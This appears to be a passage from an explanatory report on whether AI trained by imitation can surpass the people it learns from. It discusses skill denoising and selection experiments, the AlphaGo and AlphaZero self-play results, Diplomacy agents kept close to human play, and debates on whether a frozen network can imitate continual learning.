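The measurement of variety also has a gap, because most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occur only once in the data. Each has only one recorded move, so the model has to carry over what it learned from similar positions. Describing its choice as a vote is therefore exact only in the opening.

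The same effect may occur in other models. A commenter on the blog post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* wrote that the weaker Maia networks, each trained on human games at a single rating level, play much better than the people in those games, but gave no figures. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

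A vote counts every teacher's opinion equally. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that instead estimates each demonstrator's expertise. Its tests use six demonstrators with 5,000 samples each, including a set where only about one action in ten is optimal. The method's designers set one of its parameters to the true share of optimal actions, which nobody would know for an ordinary dataset.

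Sampling at a low temperature is what this report calls reweighting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Removing noise is one of five ways an AI can outperform the people it imitates, according to Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). The other four are drawing on specialists, interpolating between people's answers, having better prior assumptions than people do, and using knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Abreu and colleagues later described three ways this can happen, gave a condition the data must meet for each, and tested them on invented facts.

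The researchers took the structure of a real database of facts and had a language model replace all the names with fictional ones. This produced about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the entities. The researchers trained small language models on these paragraphs and counted how many of the true facts the models could complete. Because the facts were fictional, none could have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

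The chess model can outperform the players it learned from through *skill denoising*, which requires different experts to make different errors. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

The number of experts matters a great deal. Suppose there are only five, each right about 20% of the facts, and no two ever give the same wrong answer. The right answer gets two or more votes on only about 26% of facts. On the rest, it gets either one vote, the same as each wrong answer given, or none. With 100 experts, the right answer gets around 20 votes, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong answers.

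The imitator of the lawyer and the cryptographer beat them both through *skill selection*, which requires experts to write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different level of accuracy in each. They also varied how far experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert wrote down a fact with a probability equal to their accuracy in that area. At the loosest, an expert who knew nothing about an area still wrote down 20% of its facts, all incorrectly.

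With enough experts, the models became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and they did better the more closely experts kept to their own areas. I'm less sure this experiment isolates the effect of selection, because the experts' false beliefs again seem to have been independent of each other, so some of the gain may come from denoising.

*Skill generalisation* covers questions that need one fact from each of two experts, such as who governs the place where a character called Glimmerhold died.

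A model can learn to answer two-link questions by memorising each answer, or by storing the single links and a rule for joining them. The second method needs one entry per link plus a fixed overhead, so it is simpler once the training questions sufficiently outnumber the links. Abreu and colleagues assume that training favours the simpler solution.

A model with a billion parameters was trained on the single facts and on 80,000 two-link questions that at least one expert could answer alone. It then answered 34% of the questions that required two experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut that needs no reasoning. The training questions outnumbered the links by 25,500, so the theory predicts a much higher score unless the overhead is very large. The model could complete almost all of the single facts, so on the questions it missed, it usually had both links but failed to join them.

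Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Having the model write down the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that the second method turns generalisation back into selection, since each step is now a question that some expert could answer.

Whether generalisation passes the combined ceiling again depends on the size of the parts. Cunningham's strictest grade of superhuman performance requires beating the best human on each question separately. The model is clearly superhuman if we count whole questions, because the best expert here scores zero. But somebody knew each link, so if we count links, the model has recombined what its teachers knew.

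Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out skill discovery. None of its three modes would account for a program that finds new openings by playing against itself, as some Go programs did.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Some people think the ceiling argument goes wrong at an earlier point, when it treats text prediction as imitation. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what someone writes can take more ability than writing it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.)

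One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. A person can write a line by multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233. A predictor is given 3,233 first and has to find the factors. With large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results without running it.

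*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that it is not, using chess as an example. If people have posted many games between copies of Stockfish, a model can lower its prediction error by learning to play like Stockfish, even though humans typed in the moves.

This refutes the claim that a model can learn only human abilities from human text. It doesn't refute the argument that imitation has a ceiling, because here the model learns from Stockfish, and people only copied its output. A network can learn a lot this way. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a large network from 2024 that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached grandmaster level without searching ahead.

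The prime number example is a stronger challenge to the idea that a model can't surpass the people it imitates, because no person or program in the example can factor the products. A model that learned to predict the prime factors written after each product would be better at factoring than anyone who wrote those lines, and a user could factor a product by typing it in and reading the model's continuation.

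But a predictor can also have more ability than the writer without showing it in its samples. Yudkowsky compares a predictor of human errors to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you'll make. She can imitate your mistakes without being as error-prone as you are. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes the actress learning to predict every drunk in a bar. Getting drunk herself would make her predictions worse.

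In the example of the driver with the radio, her copy had no radio to report jams, so it turned left on random evenings and averaged 76 to her 84. If the copy learned to forecast jams from the weather and the date, its prediction error would fall from 0.5 nats per evening towards zero, so training encourages it to learn this. It would then be better than the driver at forecasting jams without a radio, which she can't do at all. But its own driving would only improve from 76 to 84, because it would turn exactly when she does.

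So a predictor may have to know things that its samples don't show, depending on what kind of text comes next. A good sample contains the correct answer if the text records a fact about the world, such as the factors of a number, but if the text records a person's attempt, the sample should resemble that attempt, including its likely mistakes.

Cunningham illustrates the difference with two prompts. The first is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June, and the second is the start of a report on where observers saw Venus that day. Suppose a model has learned a pattern in the planet's movements that no astronomer has noticed. It should answer the first prompt with the same mistake an astronomer would make, and complete the second with the correct position. The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham says he knows of no clear case of a language model outperforming humans in this way.

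Chess offers some evidence that a network can have more skill than it displays. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* examines Maia-3, a recent network in a family that imitates human players. When Maia-3 is set to imitate stronger players, it uses deeper layers, although its parameters stay the same. When it imitates a beginner, it therefore seems to contain machinery that it isn't using. That machinery still comes from modelling stronger humans, so this doesn't show that the network has any skill they lack.

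The main weakness of Yudkowsky's argument is that a training objective can reward an ability that training never produces. He grants, for example, that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers. Critics made this point in comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and one wrote that what a loss function would "like" a system to do is a very poor guide to what it will do. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who think that imitating human text gives a model no reason to learn abilities humans lack, and he is right that those people are mistaken.

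Planetary orbits are a fair test of how much models learn in practice. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical model that has to predict the positions of Mars in the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that worked them out would predict his notes better. A footnote on the page reports that language models trained on orbits fail to apply Newton's mechanics. They seem instead to find something that fits the data well enough.

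Another commenter raised an objection from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. As a model writes a longer text, more of the words it builds on are its own, including its mistakes. This is essentially the problem the driving imitator has on unfamiliar streets. It is a real concern for long texts, but the chess models kept playing decently over games of about 38 moves, even though half the moves in each record were their own.

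### Asking for a better writer than any in the data

If a model can play many characters, perhaps a user could ask it for one who is cleverer than anyone whose writing it was trained on. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagines a prompt that starts, "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively". The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The commenter thinks the model could conceivably continue with a valid proof, by extrapolating from the abilities in its training data to those that might appear on the internet in future.

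Zhang and colleagues mention a similar system, Decision Transformer, which learns from episodes labelled with their scores. A user can then request a score higher than any in the data.

For the mathematical prompt to work, the model would need the ability to find a proof, and the prompt would have to bring that ability out. It might not, because most texts that open with such a claim were written by cranks or novelists. If a valid proof follows in one case out of a thousand, a perfect predictor that could write the proof would do so in only one sample out of a thousand, and lowering the temperature would make it even rarer. Labels like those in Decision Transformer avoid this problem by letting a user ask for quality directly, but they don't give the model the ability to find a proof.

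Roger Dearnaley, in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), argues that the ability would soon reach a limit. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself to far beyond human level.) He accepts that a very large model could be superhuman in some respects, such as writing in one pass the kind of article that groups of people produce through months of editing. But he argues that even a superb simulation of an average person is only as clever as an average person, and that the internet contains no text by anyone with an IQ of 1000 for a model to imitate.

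Dearnaley thinks that how far a model can extrapolate from examples of ordinary people depends on which effects of intelligence it has to predict. The easiest are improvements such as solving familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. It is harder to predict a larger vocabulary and reliable success at problems that less clever people only sometimes solve. It is harder still to predict the ability to solve problems that nobody in the data could solve, then how such new abilities combine, and finally what a whole society of people with those abilities would discover and teach each other. He believes the effects that are hardest to predict matter most.

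He guesses that a model trained on writers with IQs between 80 and 160 could probably extrapolate to 180, maybe to 200 and, on a generous assumption, to about 240. To go further, it would have to produce a new internet's worth of text at that level and train on it. He estimates that this would take at least 2.4 times as much text, and that each part would take 2.4 times the resources to produce, so the total would be nearly six times what it takes to simulate the first internet. Each later round would take more than the one before.

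He makes clear that the numbers are guesses, and a single IQ scale suits language models badly because they can be far better than people at one task and worse at the next. His ordering of the effects seems more useful to me than the figures. The chess models fit the first step, since they played like weak players but with fewer blunders. I know of no experiment on imitation alone that reaches the third step, where a model solves problems that nobody in its data could solve even in part.

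Dearnaley soon added a postscript that limits his argument. In mathematics, and perhaps in programming, a computer can check an answer quickly and with little computation, so a model could generate its own training data and improve far beyond human level without extrapolating from human writers. He thought we might have superhuman AI mathematicians long before comparable AI scientists, because in the sciences it takes much longer to find out whether a result is correct. According to the supplement with the Brahe example, signs of novel mathematical work by AI appeared after it was drafted in early 2025.

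## Go programs with and without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so no computer can try every continuation. But a program can work out exactly who won a finished game, which is the kind of quick, reliable check that Dearnaley had in mind for mathematics.

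Between 2015 and 2017, the AI company DeepMind built a series of Go programs that went from copying human moves to using no human games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still uses these results to explain how a program can learn from scratch. The results are useful for this question because DeepMind measured the effects of imitation, search and practice separately.

### From human moves to a champion

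Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with behaviour cloning, training a network to predict human moves in about 29 million positions. The positions came from 160,000 games that strong players, ranked 6 to 9 dan, had played on an online server. In positions it hadn't seen before, the network's most probable move matched the person's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) notes that the person's move was among the network's top five almost 90% of the time.

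The network was much less impressive as a player. Without looking ahead, it was rated 1,517 on a scale that works like the chess ratings above. Two older programs that had reached 6 dan on the same server were rated 1,929 and 1,888, and one dan is roughly 230 points, so the network seems to have been one or two grades weaker than the weakest people it copied. This rough comparison fits the earlier point that imperfect imitation mostly lowers a score.

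The second step was *self-play*, in which a program learns from games against itself. The researchers made a copy of the network and had it play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Because the two networks started out identical, the improvement came from the results of the games.

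The third step was to look ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and uses a network to decide which moves are worth trying. AlphaGo, the complete program, judged the positions it reached in two ways. It quickly played out the rest of the game from each one with a simple policy that imitated human moves, and it used a *value network*, which had learned from self-play games to predict the winner.

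| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network alone | 1,517 |
| With search and quick playouts | 2,416 |
| With search and the value network | 2,177 |
| With search and both | 2,890 |
| The same, running on many machines | 3,140 |

The version of AlphaGo with quick playouts had learned only from human games, yet search raised its rating by about 900 points, to around 8 dan, near the top of the range in its data. The extra information came from the rules of Go, which let the program calculate where a move would lead. Adding the value network raised the rating by almost 500 more points, bringing it close to the 2,908 of Fan Hui, the European champion. The version that ran on many machines beat Fan 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

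Imitation was still useful in the finished program, where the human-trained network guided the search better than the self-play network did, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on a single best move. A search needs several good candidates, which it then compares to find the best one.

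### The same design without human games

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started with random moves and learned only from self-play. They also trained a second network of the same design on human games and gave it a similar search, so the two players differed mainly in the source of their training data.

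The human-trained network chose the same move as a professional 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It was also a much stronger player and beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. We would expect this from the ceiling argument.

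According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the human-trained player was stronger for about the first 20 hours and levelled off at a rating of around 3,500 after 40 hours. That plateau is the limit of a human-trained network with a fixed amount of search. It isn't the limit of human play, since it is far above Fan Hui's rating. The player could search ahead during a game, but it didn't learn from the results.

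After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, that network was rated 3,055, compared with 1,517 for the original network trained to imitate humans. Self-play doesn't explain the whole difference, because the newer network also had a better design.

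A program that starts from human games can also surpass human players. AlphaGo Master began with a network trained on human moves, but its further training used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, so its target was no longer the human move. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and had a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero then beat it 89–11. That result doesn't show how much the human games hurt AlphaGo Master, if at all, because AlphaGo Master also used board features that people had designed by hand.

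### How a program can learn from its own play

AlphaGo Zero's method is a form of *expert iteration*, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced and tested on the board game Hex. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the planning algorithm as an expert and the network as an apprentice that imitates it. As the apprentice improves, it helps the expert plan better.

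1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who is winning.
2. The search simulates 1,600 continuations and keeps count of how often it tries each move.
3. The program chooses a move according to these counts and plays on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's counts and its estimates match the actual results.
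5. The new network guides the search in the next batch of games.

Each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move),

where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Results run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly, but it shrinks as the search visits them, so a move that keeps leading to bad positions loses its advantage.

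Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, but the search finds that A wins 45% of the time and B wins 55%, for average results of −0.1 and 0.1. If c is 1 and these averages stay the same, the search spends about 177 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,423 on B. The network then learns to give B a probability of 0.89. In the next round, the search spends only about 19 simulations on A and uses the rest to look further ahead after B.

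Step 4 is ordinary behaviour cloning, so the ceiling argument applies to it. The network is trained to imitate the program with search, and it doesn't surpass that program. Even after 40 days, the network was more than 2,000 points weaker without search than with it. But adding search to the improved network makes a stronger program for the network to imitate in the next round. The ceiling rises each round, as long as search finds something the network has missed. Someone who copied only the finished network would get its strength without the process that produced it.

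A program that learns from itself could also reinforce its own mistakes. AlphaGo Zero had some protection against this because the rules of Go score every finished game exactly. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, so the network's estimates can become accurate there first. Searches from earlier positions can then rely on those estimates. A new network also replaced the current best one in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match between them.

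The search could also miss a good move because the network gave it almost no probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how adding random noise to the network's probabilities for the move about to be played ensures that the search can try any legal move. Silver and colleagues gave this noise a weight of 25%.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the approach to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero became superhuman at all three.

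### What the programs discovered

The most famous example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, notes that the move was on the fifth line from the edge, while a Go proverb recommends the third line for territory and the fourth for influence. According to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), the move confused Lee and soon proved crucial to AlphaGo's victory. This version of AlphaGo had started from human games, and they didn't stop it from finding the move.

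Move 37 is probably not the best example of discovery in the strict sense, because a stone on the fifth line isn't a new kind of move. People were surprised that AlphaGo played it in that position. AlphaGo's frequent use of *3-3 invasions*, which place a stone deep inside a corner, is closer to reweighting, since professionals knew the move but used it less. Halina also describes the "giant crawl", a corner sequence that people now attribute to AlphaGo, in which a player repeatedly plays on the second line. According to another proverb, that is the route to defeat.

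AlphaGo Zero provides a clearer record of discovery, because Silver and colleagues tracked which corner openings it played during its three days of training. After 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was a 3-3 invasion that is also common among human professionals. Later the program switched to a different variation. It found all three sequences without human games to copy, and only the last was previously unknown to people.

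AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go in the same order as people do. *Ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but the program learned them only late in training. It eventually chose the same move as professionals about half the time, so it rediscovered a lot of human knowledge along with the new strategies.

According to Halina, professionals generally agreed before AlphaGo that people were approaching perfect play. Lee Sedol said after his defeat that "moves humans may have thought are creative, were actually conventional".

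People then learned from the programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to judge the moves, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. They found that players' decisions may have improved after superhuman programs appeared, and that the improvement coincided with more moves that nobody had played before. A more recent study, described in the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, examined nearly 750,000 moves and found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI.

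Such studies could be biased if the judge is a Go program, since it may favour moves that resemble its own. This is a fairly small worry in Go, because those programs beat everyone. The novelty is also partly imitation, since a player who copies an opening from a program makes a move that is new to human play but was discovered by the program.

### Why discovery was cheap

Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A program that knows the rules can simulate the consequences of a move without error and score a finished game without human judgement. It can also play games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

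DeepMind's researchers described the program as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a "blank slate". The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts that he saw the program as a hybrid that also benefits from human knowledge in its design, and that he pointed out it can't handle variations of the game without more training. Silver and colleagues list what they built in, including the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value. None of this is a strategy, so the program still made its discoveries itself. But Marcus's point about retraining limits what these discoveries prove, because a program that needs millions of exactly scored games can't simply move on to a task without them.

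*MiniZero* (2023) mentions that researchers have extended AlphaZero's method to finding better ways of multiplying matrices and sorting lists. A computer can check the results of both tasks, as it can in Go, and training language models on checked answers also relies on this.

### Diplomacy, where other players' habits matter

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and winning without such cooperation is almost impossible. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

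In a balanced two-player game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that reaches an equilibrium through self-play won't lose on average, whatever its opponent does. This theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to a game with seven players who need each other's help. A group of programs can settle on its own conventions for who supports whom, which a human player may not understand.

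*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) found that DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, both DORA and a program based on human data did poorly among players with different habits. A single DORA did no better than average among six programs based on human data, and a single program based on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA.

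A Diplomacy agent that started from human games still drifted away from human conventions during self-play. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further through self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

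Bakhtin and colleagues dealt with drift by making it costly. Their agents, called Diplodocus, plan their moves to maximise

expected score − λ × KL divergence from the agent to a human-imitating policy.

The number λ sets how strongly the rule penalizes an agent for departing from human play. Because the divergence is measured from the agent to the imitator, the penalty is small for leaving out human mistakes but large for choosing actions that people almost never take. The best policy under this rule gives each action a probability proportional to its human probability × exp(expected score / λ).

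Suppose people choose an order 5% of the time, although it would earn two percentage points more than the usual one. The agent chooses it 6% of the time at λ = 0.1, 28% of the time at λ = 0.01, and practically always at λ = 0.001.

When planning a turn, Diplodocus treats the players as a mixture of types with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, from those who mainly pursue their score (low λ) to those who stay close to human habits (high λ). After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so human habits barely constrain it, though it still predicts fairly human behaviour from the others.

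The researchers tested the programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous. The organisers paid players by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion. Each program played 50 games. An equal share of the points among seven players would be 14.3%.

| Program | How it trained | Average score against people |
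|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play, with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play, with a weaker pull for some player types | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | maximised its score against human imitators | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 |

In a rating that corrects for opponents and starting positions, the two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, while BRBot ranked sixth and DORA thirty-second. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the margins of error, which are one standard error, are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to luck.

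In games among programs only, the Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28%. A program that started from human data and then trained freely scored 15%, just above DORA's 13%. A version that limited its drift from human conventions scored 20%. An older program that only imitated people scored 6%, so staying with human strategies didn't produce strong play either.

In Go and chess, too, a program can improve on human play without moving far from it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that a search kept close to a human-imitating policy won more than 85% of its games against that policy alone, and also predicted people's moves better. The search predicts better because people also look ahead when they play, and a network that chooses moves without searching doesn't capture this.

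BRBot had no penalty for unusual moves, yet it scored ten points more than DORA, probably because it had trained against imitations of people while DORA had trained against itself. This suggests that the danger lies in mispredicting people rather than in making unusual moves. A winning position in Go is winning whether or not the opponent understands it, so leaving human conventions can be pure improvement. In Diplomacy, supporting a neighbour's attack helps only if the neighbour makes that attack, so an unfamiliar strategy is an improvement only if the program has correctly predicted how people will respond.

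## A frozen copy of a system that learns

AlphaGo Zero changed as it played, and people change too. A driver who has just moved to a new town gets home faster after a month than on her first evening. An imitator that copied her well enough to reproduce this improvement ought to improve as well. The ceiling argument doesn't cover this case, because it compares an imitator with a teacher whose habits stay the same.

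In simple cases, a frozen copy of a system that learns can still improve with experience. Suppose a thousand drivers each move to a different town, where they can get home from a crossroads by turning left, going straight on or turning right. The three routes score 60, 75 and 90, in an order that varies from town to town. Every driver tries each route once and then repeats the best one. Across all the recordings of these drivers, the three directions are equally common, so an imitator that sees only the crossroads picks at random in a new town and averages 75, however many trips it makes. If the imitator also sees a record of its own earlier trips and their scores, it learns to try each route and then repeat the best. Over thirty evenings it averages 88.5, the same as the drivers.

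The only change to behaviour cloning is that the policy's input now includes the whole history so far, including scores. When the teacher is a learning program, researchers call this *algorithm distillation*. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) shows that the best possible student gives each action the same probability as the teacher does, after every history the teacher could have produced. The student's best possible performance therefore rises with experience, and on the thirtieth evening it equals the teacher's performance on her thirtieth evening.

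But if the recordings stop after thirty evenings, the training objective doesn't constrain what the network does on the sixtieth evening. A driver might discover a shortcut in her second month, and whether her copy would too depends on how the network generalises.

### Why a frozen network might stop improving

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a frozen copy wouldn't keep up with a system that keeps learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he imagines a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, watching a deep Q network learn the Atari game Breakout. The deep Q network starts with random parameters and improves by adjusting them over a million steps, while the transformer learns to predict its moves. We then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play by repeatedly choosing the most likely next move. Byrnes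 doesn't think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than anything it had watched, as a real learner can.

He accepts that an ideal predictor would. *Solomonoff induction* is a theoretical method that considers every program a computer could run and favours those that predict the data well, especially short ones. One of those programs is the deep Q network together with the rule that updates its weights. With enough data, the predictor would settle on that program and could run it for as long as we liked. Nobody can build such a predictor, because it would need unlimited computation.

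A transformer's training searches a much smaller set of possibilities: the computations a transformer can do in a *forward pass* (one run of the input through its layers). Training settles on the one that comes closest to the deep Q network. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that computation to contain a second network of a different design, learning by its own method over millions of steps.

His claim is about long periods of learning. He grants that a language model can learn from the text in its context, and that this can imitate a few steps of weight changes. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person, Joe, as he is today, and as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. But he doubts that they can imitate how Joe changes over that month in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from their training data.

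A commenter on the essay gave a more technical reason for doubt. In a single pass, a transformer can carry out at most about as many learning steps as it has layers, however much it reads, so a hundred layers would allow far fewer than a million steps. The transformer can do more by writing text and reading it back, since each *token* (a word or piece of a word) starts a new pass. However, only the token returns from the last layer to the first, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits. Byrnes puts AlphaZero's network at 30 million weights, so at 16 bits per weight, writing them all out once would take about 29 million tokens. An exact copy would have to write the equivalent after every update.

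A copy needn't be exact to be useful, and other commenters thought notes might be enough. A model that invented a concept could write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and further training could make it better at this. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment. Someone trains a language model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, then gives it linear algebra textbooks to read. Almost every sentence in them explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of another. A student makes progress because weeks of study change her brain, but the model reads every page, and its own notes, with the same weights. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't build on the subject, though he says nobody has run the experiment.

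He is probably right that notes are a poor substitute for expertise, but ordinary tests of language models can do little to confirm his view. He says a model that finishes a programming job that would take a person eight hours may not have learned anything, because it has already read more code than anyone could in a lifetime. A fair test needs a skill that the model has been shown to lack at the start.

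### From Elo 2500 to Elo 3500

Byrnes had proposed such a test in 2025, in an online exchange with Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher whose safety plan relies on AIs that imitate people. Suppose AlphaZero learns chess by self-play until it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stops. A transformer trains on records of AlphaZero at every stage from 0 to 2500. The test is whether the transformer can then keep improving to 3500 with no self-play and no change to its weights. A player rated 3500 can expect to score 99.7% of the points against one rated 2500.

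Byrnes felt very strongly that it couldn't, and Wyeth at first agreed, calling the claim that it could "certainly false". When Byrnes asked why he was more hopeful about imitating human scientists, Wyeth said he had been thinking of current methods. He said a future imitator could reach 3500 if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. This changed the test, which had ruled out self-play. On the original test, with the methods available then, the two agreed.

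The pseudonymous essayist gwern argued that a language model could do what AlphaZero does by writing it out. For Go, the model would write down the board's 361 points and an estimated value for a move at each. It would then consider the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, estimate who is ahead in the resulting positions, and use those estimates to correct the move values for the original board. Training on the corrected board would teach the model to predict the better values immediately next time. The model would then repeat the process with another position, starting a new game when one ends.

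At 722 tokens per board, the 211 positions come to about 152,000 tokens, which fits in the 200,000 that gwern assumed a model could read at once. Playing a 200-move game this way would take about 30 million tokens, and playing as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its first three days would take about 150 trillion. gwern conceded that the scheme would probably be a lot less efficient than the original but thought it would work in principle.

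Byrnes didn't particularly disagree. His point was that something has to change the weights as the system runs, and in gwern's scheme a training step does this. Without it, the model would lose access to most of its search for one move, and what that search had found, while searching for the next. So the scheme doesn't show that a frozen model could pass the test, though it weakens the idea that a language model needs a separate search program to improve at Go.

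Wyeth went further and proposed a system whose training objective is always to match a human's behaviour. Because humans learn, the system would have to learn too, and it could do so by changing its own weights in ways that imitation training had taught it. He conceded that building it would first require a good continual-learning algorithm, and that notes alone would probably not be enough, but he saw no principled reason why it couldn't be practical.

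Byrnes calls building something that learns as AlphaZero does "reverse-engineering AlphaZero", and says that whatever then updates the weights is a learning algorithm with its own objective. But when Wyeth described his proposal in more detail, Byrnes agreed with part of it. He accepted that imitation could in principle identify the teacher's learning algorithm if engineers wrote down a family of algorithms that included it.

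This dispute is partly about words. Wyeth calls the system an imitator because training it to match a human selected its learning rule, whereas Byrnes looks at what changes the weights afterwards. They could agree on everything the machine does and still describe it differently. Either way, the copy's later discoveries would come from its new experience, as AlphaZero's came from its games. The recordings would have supplied only a method for using that experience.

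Byrnes and Wyeth disagree about the facts of whether anyone could find a human-like learning rule this way with a reasonable amount of computation. To judge a candidate rule, you have to run it long enough to see what it learns, and running even one large learning algorithm takes a lot of computation. Byrnes says that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms choose among options that amount to about 100 bits, far less than the information in the source code of a learning algorithm. Wyeth expects the search to start from strong assumptions about how learning works, which would make it much shorter. Neither can point to a large system that settles the question. Wyeth also said that scepticism like Byrnes's had made his predictions worse, and that he now leaned slightly towards betting that occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning would be enough.

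### Algorithm distillation

The experiments on smaller learners begin with *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method that later work builds on. The DeepMind researchers ran reinforcement learning programs on thousands of small tasks and saved everything each program did as it improved. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding record. On new tasks, the transformer's weights stayed fixed, and it could learn only from the record of its own attempts. Improving by trial and error without changing any weights is called *in-context reinforcement learning*.

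In a task called Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It receives its position at each step and a reward at the goal, which stays in the same place between attempts. Over 1,000 attempts at a new goal, the student improved from poor to nearly optimal play. A comparison student, which had learned only from expert play, failed to explore and didn't improve in most of the tasks.

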